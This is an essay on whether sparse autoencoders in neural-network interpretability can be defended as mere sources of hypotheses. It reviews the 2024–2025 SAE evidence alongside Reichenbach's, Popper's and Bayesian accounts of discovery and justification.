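# Discovery and Justification in Findings from Sparse Autoencoders

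## Sparse dictionaries and the proposal to use them as sources of hypotheses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short sum of learned directions. People can describe many of these directions in a few words, such as "Arabic text", "references to a particular bridge" or "errors in computer code". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, use these directions to form hypotheses about the larger network. The method has well-known flaws, and since 2025 a common reply has been that they matter less if researchers use SAEs only to find hypotheses, which they then test properly. This reply draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a hypothesis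 and what supports it.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemma splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, and these vectors are called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because single neurons tend to respond to a mixture of concepts, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) notes in its primer on sparse autoencoders.

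*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper that applied SAEs to a commercial model, starts from two hypotheses about how networks store information. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents meaningful properties, or features, as directions in its activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network also represents more features than the space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

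For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could store three features in it by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the activation points along its direction and has a negative component along the other two, so the feature is easy to recover. If all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once.

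An SAE has both hypotheses built into its design. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into the values of $F$ units:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is the direction that unit $i$ looks for, $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset that works as a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from these values:

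$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$ plus a sum in which each unit $i$ contributes its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, scaled by its value. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average ($\mathbb{E}$) over a large sample of activations:

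$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2\right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the values of the active units, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of the decoder direction, $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every direction to match, without changing the reconstruction or which units are active. A popular alternative drops the penalty, keeps only the $k$ largest units for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

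Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the units were dead, meaning they stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens. No term in the loss measures whether a unit means anything to a person. Templeton and colleagues use the loss as a proxy for interpretability, but say they have little confidence that it is the best one.

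The full set of learned directions is the dictionary, and each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Much of the literature calls latents features, but a feature is a property that the network itself represents, if the hypotheses above are right. Whether a given latent matches any feature is an open question in each case.

### From a latent to a claim about the network

Training does not name the latents it produces. The history of one that became famous, number 31,164,353 in the largest of the Anthropic dictionaries, shows how a latent becomes a finding.

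Templeton and colleagues first collected the texts on which the latent was most active. Essentially all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so they gave it a label, or short description, naming the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues then asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fit about a thousand activating passages, from 0 if the label had nothing to do with the passage to 3 if it cleanly identified the activating text. Passages with strong activations scored very well. Weaker activations also came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and assorted monuments. They list several possible reasons: activation strength may represent the network's confidence, the dictionary may have separated its latents badly, or the label may be slightly wrong.

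This procedure measures specificity, which is whether the bridge is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active when the bridge is present. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In every language, this latent had the highest average activation of all the latents.

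A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to label and score by hand, so a language model usually compares passages with high and low activation and proposes a label. A model then predicts from the label where the latent will be active, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Peng and colleagues point out that the choice of passages affects the score. A vague label may be enough to tell the strongest passages from random ones, while a narrow label misses passages with middling activation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, stress that averages over a whole dictionary can also mislead. In their extreme example, a dictionary would get an excellent average score even though most of its latents stood for particular pairs of adjacent tokens and only a small remainder contributed meaningfully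 to reconstruction.

The evidence so far is correlational, so researchers intervene on a latent to test whether it affects what the network does. Ablation subtracts the latent's contribution, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, from the activation before the rest of the network runs. Steering increases the contribution, often by fixing the latent at a high value. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge latent at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

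They regard steering results of this kind as compelling evidence that the labels match how the model uses the latents. The argument has some force, because the labels came from contexts in which a latent was active, and the steering took place in contexts in which it was not. But they concede in the paper's abstract that the field lacks rigorous methods for judging whether latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

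The bridge latent was easy to label, since the first label anyone would think of was about right. A latent from the smallest dictionary was harder. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program, which fit at least three labels: Python errors, spelling mistakes, or mistakes in code generally. Templeton and colleagues found that it was also active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid inputs, but not on the misspelling in an English sentence. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them. They then steered the model with the latent. When they fixed it at three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. When they fixed it at a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given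 without the fault.

This is a recognisable form of hypothesis testing, in which the researchers considered rival labels and chose cases to distinguish between them. In each test, though, they observed or altered the latent itself.

Two extensions of the method, transcoders and attribution graphs, matter for later findings. A transcoder resembles an SAE but uses the activations at one layer to construct the output of a later one, so its latents describe a step of computation instead of a state. An attribution graph is a diagram of how much the active latents contribute to each other and to the model's output on a single prompt.

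### The comparisons of 2025

Researchers have no list of the features that a language model really uses, so they can't check a dictionary against one. Smith and colleagues (2025) gave this as a reason for their doubts, and Korznikov (2026) still treats it as the critical problem. One way around it is to test the dictionary on a practical task. If latents capture what the network represents, they should help with some task that can be described without mentioning latents, and researchers can then compare them with other methods on equal terms.

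*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE latents using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from a network's activations. The study used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. It trained one set of probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B and another on SAE latents for the same model. It also tested harder conditions, with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong training labels, where one might expect a short list of meaningful latents to help. The latents gave no consistent advantage. They seemed useful for spotting spurious correlations and poor data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. The paper does not rule out that SAEs are useful elsewhere.

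Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts. For detection, they generated texts with and without each concept, and four simpler methods beat the SAE, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. For steering, they picked the latent that best predicted a concept, increased its activation, and had a language model judge whether the reply was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning the model both worked better than steering with the SAE.

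An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction usually loses some. A probe on the raw activation therefore usually has more information to use, which makes the detection results less surprising. Peng and colleagues speculate that the steering result arises because developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an instruction. The steering question remains unsettled, however, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims in its subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

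The most consequential result came from a March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues. They chose a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probes had to work on kinds of data not seen in training, including new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalize better, because it would not fit accidental patterns in the training set, but it generalized worse. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data. A probe using about twenty latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, and a single latent could not fit even the training set. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

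The team announced that it would give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority for the moment. It did not call them useless, and said that it based the decision on several parallel failures because this experiment alone did not justify it. The post also reports a success. Among the latents that best separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. They looked at the data and saw that only the harmless set contained questions. The latent had led them to a flaw in the dataset, which they could then confirm by reading the examples, without relying on the latent.

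### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues based a general defence on cases like these. They divide the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is an input or an output. In probing and steering it is an input, because the researcher already has a concept such as "basketball player" or "Golden Gate Bridge" in mind and wants to detect or produce it. Many good methods exist for known concepts, and these are the tasks on which SAEs did worse than other methods. In other tasks the concept is the output. The researcher may want to find out which properties of a headline predict how many readers will engage with it, or what a model represents when it adds two numbers or has finished the first line of a poem. An SAE can supply a long list of candidates without anyone naming them in advance, which a linear probe cannot do because it needs labelled examples.

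The positive side of this account rests on work on generating hypotheses from labelled texts and on Anthropic's studies of the internal "biology" of language models. *Position*, the version of the paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, keeps the same division. Its title no longer includes the advice against using SAEs on known concepts, and its abstract now uses "even if" instead of "while" to introduce the concession that SAEs may be less effective there.

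Others had reached similar views less directly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) called their results substantially more negative than their earlier ones. A commenter on the post replied that the results are not very important to anyone who only ever wanted SAEs for unsupervised discovery, but admitted disappointment, having hoped for wider uses.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the probing paper and the DeepMind post, was more explicit in an exchange on X that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the discussion under the post. Nanda said the original hopes for SAEs were that they would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and decompose the activations completely. His team had tested the second and third hopes. He considered the first still promising, though a weaker claim on its own. Most of the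 attractive applications, he wrote, were now "hypothesis generation and discovery", and he was unsure whether that was enough to make SAEs the central focus of the field. Another participant grouped SAEs with clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labelled examples and often draw the boundaries in odd places. This participant considered SAEs good for a first look, but thought a method trained on labelled examples would probably do better once a researcher has a hypothesis.

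Marks disagreed with Nanda about what the experiments had tested. He argued that they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, with every latent clear and nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few latents might do no better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one. A negative result would therefore count against the usefulness of interpretability for such tasks. He did accept poor reconstruction and unclear latents as evidence against SAEs in particular. As a fairer test, he proposed letting people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may rely on.

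Nanda replied that the results as a whole had changed his mind, and that the size of the gap worried him. He said slightly worse performance would have been fine, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept for the model. The post partly supports Marks's point, since Smith and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they are much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

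Marks seems to have the stronger argument here. A benchmark that people label by their own idea of harm is a poor way to find out which categories the network uses. A reader in the same discussion illustrated this with an invented concept, "schmarmful intent", which agrees with the benchmark's harmful intent in nearly every case but not all. If the network represents schmarmful intent, a latent that captured it exactly would lose points wherever the two concepts differ. The argument weakens one kind of evidence against SAEs, but it gives no positive reason to trust them.

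Marks also did not want to limit SAEs to discovery. He attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unforeseen problems, and more to overseeing what a model does when no labelled data isolate the relevant part of its computation. In his own work, he had used latents to remove a known gender bias from an occupation classifier without data labelled for gender, although he granted that simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

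Peng and colleagues divide tasks by whether SAEs are likely to be worth using for them. Many readers draw from this division a further defence of SAEs, about evidence. Dictionaries are known to leave things out, one latent can take over cases that belong to another, and repeating the training produces a different dictionary. According to the defence, these flaws do not matter if a latent is only a suggestion, because testing will separate good suggestions from bad ones, whatever their origin. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's separation of the context of discovery from the context of justification seems to support this argument.

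If researchers take only their hypotheses from a dictionary, the argument goes, its flaws stop mattering once testing begins. This is clearly true for the question marks in DeepMind's dataset, because the test was to read the data. The argument is harder to defend for the bridge latent, where the claim was about the inside of the network and the tests relied on the latent itself. The score depended on where the latent was active, and the intervention pushed along its direction.

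## Discovery and justification in the philosophy of science

Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton both set out methods for reaching new knowledge, and both thought the origin of a hypothesis mattered because a claim reached by a good method was better supported. Bacon told investigators to collect observations in tables, evaluate the tables, and refine the first results with further experiments. Newton tried to deduce general propositions from phenomena, and considered them more secure than propositions checked only by their consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* entry, philosophers now attribute "probative force" to such methods, because the same steps lead to a claim and validate it.

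### Pedigree and consequences

Christiaan Huygens took the opposing view, that investigators establish a proposition by comparing its consequences with what they observe. Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, gives an example from the same century. A suction pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet, and Galileo's pupil Torricelli suggested that the weight of the air pushes the water up. He could not observe this directly, but if he was right, the air should also hold up a column of mercury. Since mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, that column should be about 34/14 feet high, or a little under two and a half feet. Torricelli built the apparatus, and the mercury stood at about 30 inches. Pascal added that the column should be shorter at higher altitudes, and his brother-in-law found that it was more than three inches shorter at the top of a mountain than at the bottom. These measurements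 support Torricelli's explanation regardless of how he came to think of it.

Most writers on method in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries nevertheless sided with Bacon and Newton. Laudan (1981), in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, tried to explain why later philosophers changed sides. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, summarises his account, in which the two camps are "generators" and "consequentialists". The generators wanted certainty, and testing consequences cannot provide it, because a theory that nobody has thought of might predict the same results. Laudan allows that someone could be certain after examining every consequence of a theory, or after listing every possible theory and rejecting all but one, but few people thought they could do either. Once philosophers accepted that the generative methods were fallible too, testing consequences no longer looked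 inferior.

The other part of Laudan's explanation concerns what scientists were trying to discover. Someone who has heated several gases might reach "all gases expand when heated" by following a rule. No comparable rule seems likely to produce a complicated theory, so it makes more sense to let people invent the theory however they can and test it afterwards.

In 1840 William Whewell divided discovery into three parts: a "happy thought", the work of bringing known facts under the new idea, and verification. He thought that no method could produce the happy thought, but that the second part, if done properly, already gave the idea some support. Later philosophers mostly kept his view of the happy thought and dropped his view of the second part.

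### Reichenbach and Popper

The terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" come from Hans Reichenbach. In a doctoral thesis on the subject, Nyrup traces them to a debate about induction at a 1934 conference in Prague, where Reichenbach defended the view that scientists have rational grounds for choosing between theories. The distinction was older, as Richardson points out in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but Reichenbach's 1938 book helped make it standard.

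In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) begins by separating the theory of knowledge from psychology. He writes that people's thinking is vague and often leaves out steps that a complete argument would need. He thinks psychologists should study this thinking as it happens, while philosophers should replace it with a "rational reconstruction", which connects the same starting point to the same conclusion by steps that can be justified. He compares the reconstruction to a mathematician's published proof, which may look very different from the reasoning that led to it.

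*On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* (Aufrecht, 2018) argues that Reichenbach's context of justification covers only the descriptive task he gives philosophers, which is to reconstruct a scientist's thinking. Judging whether the reconstructed argument is valid and reliable is a separate, critical task. The reconstruction has to correspond to the original thinking, so if the scientist made a logical error, it must contain the error. An argument can therefore belong to the context of justification and still be a bad argument. On this reading, Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification is not a contrast between inventing a hypothesis and testing it, although it is easy to read it that way.

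The correspondence requirement also applies to assumptions. If the argument for a hypothesis depends on an assumption that the scientist took from whatever suggested the hypothesis, a faithful reconstruction has to include that assumption. Reichenbach's distinction is not a reason to leave it out, even though it entered at the stage of discovery.

In *The Problem of Induction*, an extract from his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper (1959) makes the stronger claim that conceiving a theory neither calls for nor permits logical analysis. He holds that how an idea occurs to someone is a factual question for psychologists, and that the logic of knowledge deals only with whether the idea survives testing. He adds that "there is no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas".

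Popper also rejected Reichenbach's view that observations could make a theory more probable. He thought that scientists could test a theory only by deducing predictions from it, preferably ones that the currently accepted theory contradicts, and seeing whether they fail. If one fails, the theory is false. If they all succeed, the theory is "corroborated" for the time being, but no more probable than before. On Popper's account, therefore, neither its origin nor its success in tests can make a hypothesis probable.

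Popper's claim about new ideas is harder to defend. In the early 1980s Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote a program called BACON that looked for regularities in numerical data, for example by checking whether one quantity stayed constant or whether two were linearly related. It could reproduce Kepler's third law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such programs could not select the relevant data or the form of law to look for on their own, so they are weak evidence for a general method of discovery. But even a perfect method would show only that Popper was wrong about invention. People could still test whether the laws it produced were true without asking how the method worked.

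### Several theses under one name

Popper's claim about invention is separate from his claim about testing, but the literature often confuses such claims. Laudan complains that people have talked more rubbish about this topic than about almost any other in the philosophy of science. He notes that Norwood Russell Hanson, the best-known defender of a logic of discovery, recommended a method for evaluating hypotheses, while Reichenbach, who excluded discovery from philosophy, recommended a rule for finding regularities in nature.

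In 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene listed seven distinctions that people had drawn under the names of discovery and justification. Four of them matter here:

- Discovery comes first in time, and justification follows.
- Discovery and justification are different kinds of process, one a matter of psychology and the other governed by logic or rules.
- Discovery belongs to historians, psychologists and sociologists, and justification belongs to philosophers.
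- Describing how people came to accept a claim differs from evaluating whether the claim is justified.

The first claim, that discovery and justification are separate stages, is the easiest to reject. Scientists often test part of an idea while they are still working out the rest, and Schickore, in *Genres of justification*, reports that most historians and philosophers consider the division into two stages empirically wrong. But even if a chemist tests each part of an idea within an hour of thinking of it, so that there are no separate stages, a colleague can still ask whether the evidence supports each part.

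The second and third can fail in the same way. If inventing hypotheses were as orderly as BACON's search, the contrast between creative discovery and logical testing would disappear, but the resulting laws would still need evidence. The division between disciplines has already lost most of its support, since philosophers now routinely use historical and psychological research. That change did not affect the evidence for any hypothesis.

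Hoyningen-Huene concluded that only the last distinction, between fact and norm, was common ground. Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer express it as the difference between asking how someone came to accept a claim and asking whether the claim is justified. Aufrecht objects that this is not what Reichenbach meant, since his context of justification is largely descriptive. Schickore thinks the separation is convincing in the abstract but that nobody can maintain it when analysing real research. She would instead keep the contrast between what happens in the laboratory and the argument in the published paper, which is close to Reichenbach's original idea.

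### The lean thesis

Even if Hoyningen-Huene's distinction is right, it leaves open whether the history of a claim can matter to its evaluation. "Who picked these mushrooms?" and "Are these mushrooms safe to eat?" are different questions, but the answer to the first may well affect the answer to the second. The distinction is therefore not enough to justify using an unreliable source of hypotheses. Defenders of sparse dictionaries need the further claim that how a hypothesis arose does not by itself raise or lower its support (the lean thesis).

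The thesis is lean because it omits most of the claims Reichenbach and Popper attached to the distinction. It allows that discovery and testing can happen together, that discovery can be rational, and that philosophers can study discovery.

The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. He told this story publicly in 1890, about 25 years after he published the structure, and some historians of chemistry doubt that it happened. Whether it did makes no difference to the lean thesis. A dream is poor evidence about molecules, but chemists had other evidence for the ring, and that evidence is equally good if Kekulé invented the dream.

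Hempel describes a case with more detail about the testing. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis worked in a maternity division of the Vienna General Hospital where childbed fever killed 8.2% of the mothers in 1844 and 11.4% in 1846. In the neighbouring division the figures were 2.3% and 2.7%. One explanation was that a priest frightened patients into illness when he passed through the wards on his way to the dying, with an attendant ringing a bell. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route without the bell, but the death rate did not fall. He then had the women give birth on their sides, as they did in the other division, although he thought this was unlikely to help. The death rate still did not fall.

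Early in 1847 a student's scalpel cut one of Semmelweis's colleagues during an autopsy, and the colleague died with symptoms like those of the mothers. Semmelweis and his students used to come to the wards straight from dissecting bodies, so he suspected that they carried infectious matter on their hands. He ordered them to wash in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate in his division was 1.27%, slightly below the rate in the other division.

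The priest hypothesis came from people's ideas about fear, and the successful one came from an accident. Semmelweis tested each by changing one practice and counting deaths, and the counts would have been just as informative if the origins of the two hypotheses had been swapped.

The case also shows that a false hypothesis can pass such a test. Failing the test does show that a hypothesis is false, provided that the hypothesis really implies the expected result. Semmelweis first thought that matter from corpses was the only cause of the disease. Later he and his associates examined a woman with a festering cancer and then, after only routine washing, twelve other women, eleven of whom died. His first hypothesis had passed its test but was wrong, because matter from living patients could also cause the disease.

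### Hanson, Kuhn and Leplin

*The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* (Hanson, 1965) distinguishes reasons for suggesting a hypothesis from reasons for accepting it, and criticizes philosophers such as Reichenbach and Popper for confining philosophy to the second. In Hanson's account, a scientist meets surprising phenomena, sees that they would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is good reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. Hanson took this pattern from Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it abduction, and used Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse as his main example.

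Historians no longer accept Hanson's account of Kepler. The pattern is also very permissive, since many hypotheses would make the same facts unsurprising, and it does not explain how anyone thinks of the hypothesis. But even if Hanson was right that scientists have good reasons for their suggestions, the lean thesis still holds, because a reason for suggesting a hypothesis need not be a reason for believing it. When a reason does support belief, for example because the hypothesis explains facts that its rivals cannot, it counts as evidence no matter when the scientist first noticed it.

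Thomas Kuhn's *Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) caused more alarm. Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach, recalled being so shocked by Kuhn's treatment of the distinction that he put the book down unfinished. Kuhn described discovery as a long process that includes assessment. He placed the discovery of oxygen between 1774 and 1777, but thought it impossible to say exactly when it happened or who made it. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new kind of gas. Antoine Lavoisier presented an oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, but believed the gas consisted of a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat.

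This is good evidence that discovery and justification are not two separate stages. But we can still ask what evidence Lavoisier had for the oxygen theory in 1777, and whether it also supported his principle of acidity. Kuhn's claim that observation depends on theory, which Hanson shared and Pierre Duhem had partly anticipated, poses a greater difficulty. If it is true, the observations used to test a hypothesis may depend on the ideas that suggested the hypothesis.

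Leplin (1987), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, thinks that critics like Hanson had missed how much the distinction excludes from justification. Its purpose is to keep the theory of knowledge normative, so it puts every description of what scientists did under discovery, including how they tested and judged their ideas. Justification concerns whether an idea deserved approval, regardless of whether scientists approved it. A report that researchers tested a hypothesis and were convinced therefore belongs to discovery, and someone still has to ask whether the test was any good.

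Leplin also discusses how a theory's history might matter to its support. Elie Zahar had proposed in 1973 that a fact people already knew can count as a new success for a theory, as long as it did not guide the theory's construction. Zahar counted the Michelson-Morley experiment, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, as a new success for special relativity. He therefore had to deny that the experiment had guided Einstein, and Leplin remarks that Zahar had no evidence for this denial.

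If Zahar is right, an exact reading of the lean thesis has to allow for his case. The origin of special relativity would affect how much one particular result supports the theory, because a theory built to fit a result could hardly fail to fit it. That origin would not make the theory less credible in general. A defender of the lean thesis can accept this and look for a result that was not used to construct the theory.

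### Hypotheses worth pursuing

Someone who has thought of a hypothesis must decide whether to spend time on it before deciding whether to accept it. Laudan called this first decision the context of pursuit and treated it as separate from both discovery and justification. Peirce had already written about pursuit at length. Nyrup shows that in Peirce's later work, abduction does not support a hypothesis and only puts it on the list of hypotheses to test. Peirce thought the order of the list should depend on economy, meaning how much a researcher can expect to learn for a given amount of money, time and energy. An improbable hypothesis may therefore deserve an early test if refuting it would take few resources.

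In Peirce's example, a physicist comes across a new phenomenon in the laboratory. It might be related to the positions of the planets, or to a word of mystical power that the dowager empress of China spoke a year earlier. The physicist could invent such explanations forever, so the difficulty is to find one worth examining. Nyrup also cites a 1956 conference where particle physicists discussed a puzzling pattern of decays. After hearing a range of proposals, the chair felt they should stop looking for new ones and think about how to test those they had. Experiments the following year confirmed the proposal that these decays violate the conservation of parity, a symmetry between physical processes and their mirror images. Most physicists had not expected this proposal to be true.

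This is a gap in a scheme with only two contexts, but the lean thesis is about support, and a reason to pursue a hypothesis may have nothing to do with support. The physicists had reason to test parity violation although most of them thought it was false. But the source of the hypotheses determines which ones can be tested, and a test of one hypothesis gives no information about a better one that was never on the list.

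Thomas Nickles goes further than Laudan and defends a version of the older, generative view. He argues that deriving a claim from established results can support it, in addition to the support from its successful predictions. The derivation need not follow the path by which anyone found the claim, so it would support a claim that Kekulé had dreamt just as well. Scientists can construct the derivation afterwards, to show that someone with present knowledge could have discovered the claim that way. Nickles therefore brings back Newton's idea that a route to a claim can support it, but he requires a route that other people can check.

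### Sources with a track record

The mushrooms present a more serious difficulty. If an experienced picker has brought home thousands of mushrooms and nearly all were safe, then the fact that this picker chose the mushroom on the table seems to be a reason to think it is safe. So a fact about origin appears to provide support before anyone tests the mushroom.

Probability theory makes it possible to see what is going on. Salmon, who had once put Kuhn's book down, later tried to reconcile Kuhn with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* he begins by rejecting the simple scheme in which scientists only deduce consequences and check them. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, $E$ the result that it passes a test, and $G$ the fact that it came from a certain source. Bayes's theorem then gives:

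$$\frac{P(H\mid E,G)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E,G)}=\frac{P(H\mid G)}{P(\text{not }H\mid G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H,G)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H,G)}$$

The left side is the odds that the hypothesis is true after it has passed the test. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, which depend on the source's track record. The second compares how often true and false hypotheses from that source pass.

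Suppose that 90% of true hypotheses pass a test and 10% of false ones do. If one in ten hypotheses from a source is true, a hypothesis that passes has a 50% chance of being true. If only one in a hundred is true, the chance is about 8%, so the source's record matters. If the hypothesis also passes a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first, the chances rise to 90% and 45%. After it passes a third such test, they are about 99% and 88%. Hypotheses from a poor source therefore need more or better testing, but good enough testing eventually makes up for the source's poor record.

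So a source's known success rate gives its hypotheses some prior support, or counts against them if the rate is low. This is compatible with the lean thesis because the thesis includes the words "by itself". We learn nothing about a mushroom from the picker's name until we know how the picker's earlier mushrooms turned out, and that record is ordinary evidence. The record also has limits, since a picker with an excellent record in Norway may do badly in Japan, where different species grow. And to obtain the record, someone must have found out which mushrooms were safe without asking the picker.

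The calculation also assumed that a hypothesis's source has no effect on how it does in the test, because it used the same pass rates, 90% and 10%, for both sources. But $G$ appears in the second fraction too. Suppose that the picker uses a field guide that labels a picture of a poisonous species as edible. The picker will bring home the poisonous mushrooms, compare them with the guide again in the kitchen, and pass them because the second check relies on the same mislabeled picture. If such errors let 60% of the false hypotheses pass instead of 10%, a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true before the test has only about a 14% chance after passing it.

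A chemical test for the poison would not have this fault. Semmelweis's count of deaths did not have it either, since he could make the count without knowing who had suggested washing hands or why. The lean thesis depends on an unstated condition, that one can describe the test and score its result without relying on whatever produced the hypothesis. A researcher who takes a hypothesis from a sparse dictionary can appeal to the thesis only if the test meets that condition.

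## How a dictionary limits the hypotheses that can be drawn from it

A researcher who draws hypotheses from a dictionary can test only the kinds it supplies. Each latent suggests a hypothesis of the same form: the network represents some property as this direction, and the property is present in this text to this degree. A dictionary's ontology is the range of things it can express in this form. The encoder and decoder equations and the choices people make before training determine the ontology, so it is set before anyone looks at a latent.

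### What a sum of directions can express

The decoder gives each latent one direction, which makes it easy to propose that a network marks a property, such as Arabic text, by moving the activation along a line, but harder to propose that it uses a shape. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, cite evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle, and that some networks distinguish concepts by the length of the activation as well as its direction. Several latents can cover a circle, each active on one arc, but no single latent represents the whole circle. Curved representations of counts pose the same problem. Researchers can still discover a circle by studying latents as a group, as Engels and colleagues did in 2024 when they found a cluster of latents in GPT-2 that traced out a cycle on the names of weekdays.

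*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this way of describing activations with one that treats concepts as points. The second approach describes an activation as a weighted average of a few landmark points, which can lie along a curve and follow its shape.

The decoder adds together the contributions of the active latents, and each latent contributes along the same direction whatever else is active. This suits a hypothesis such as "this state combines French with a question", but is poorly suited to hypotheses about which properties belong together. If a dictionary has latents for blue, red, square and circle, a blue square next to a red circle activates the same four latents as a red square next to a blue circle, so the two sums are identical. If the network represents the two scenes differently, the difference ends up in the reconstruction error. A dictionary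 with a separate latent for each coloured shape would avoid this, but its latents would look like a list of unrelated properties to a reader, when the network might be applying one rule for combining colour with shape.

ReLU never gives a latent a negative value, so a latent can represent how strongly something is present. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, gives additivity as its reason for using ReLU. A scale with two opposite ends, such as hot and cold, usually becomes two latents with opposite directions. One latent could cover the whole scale if the constant vector sat at the cold end, but it would then be active on nearly every input, which would greatly reduce sparsity. Someone who reads only the labels will find "heat" and "cold" as separate entries and will have to compare their directions to suspect that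 they form a single scale. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes a different design for such "bidirectional features".

Because training favours few active latents, a dictionary is good for suggesting that a text involves a handful of identifiable properties, but poor for suggesting hypotheses about properties that nearly every text has or effects that build up from hundreds of small contributions. Sparsity also changes how a dictionary divides properties that occur together, as the parent and child example below shows.

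Researchers fix the number of latents before training, so rare properties may not get one. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries before a latent for them appears. The absence of a latent for a property is therefore weak evidence that the network does not represent it.

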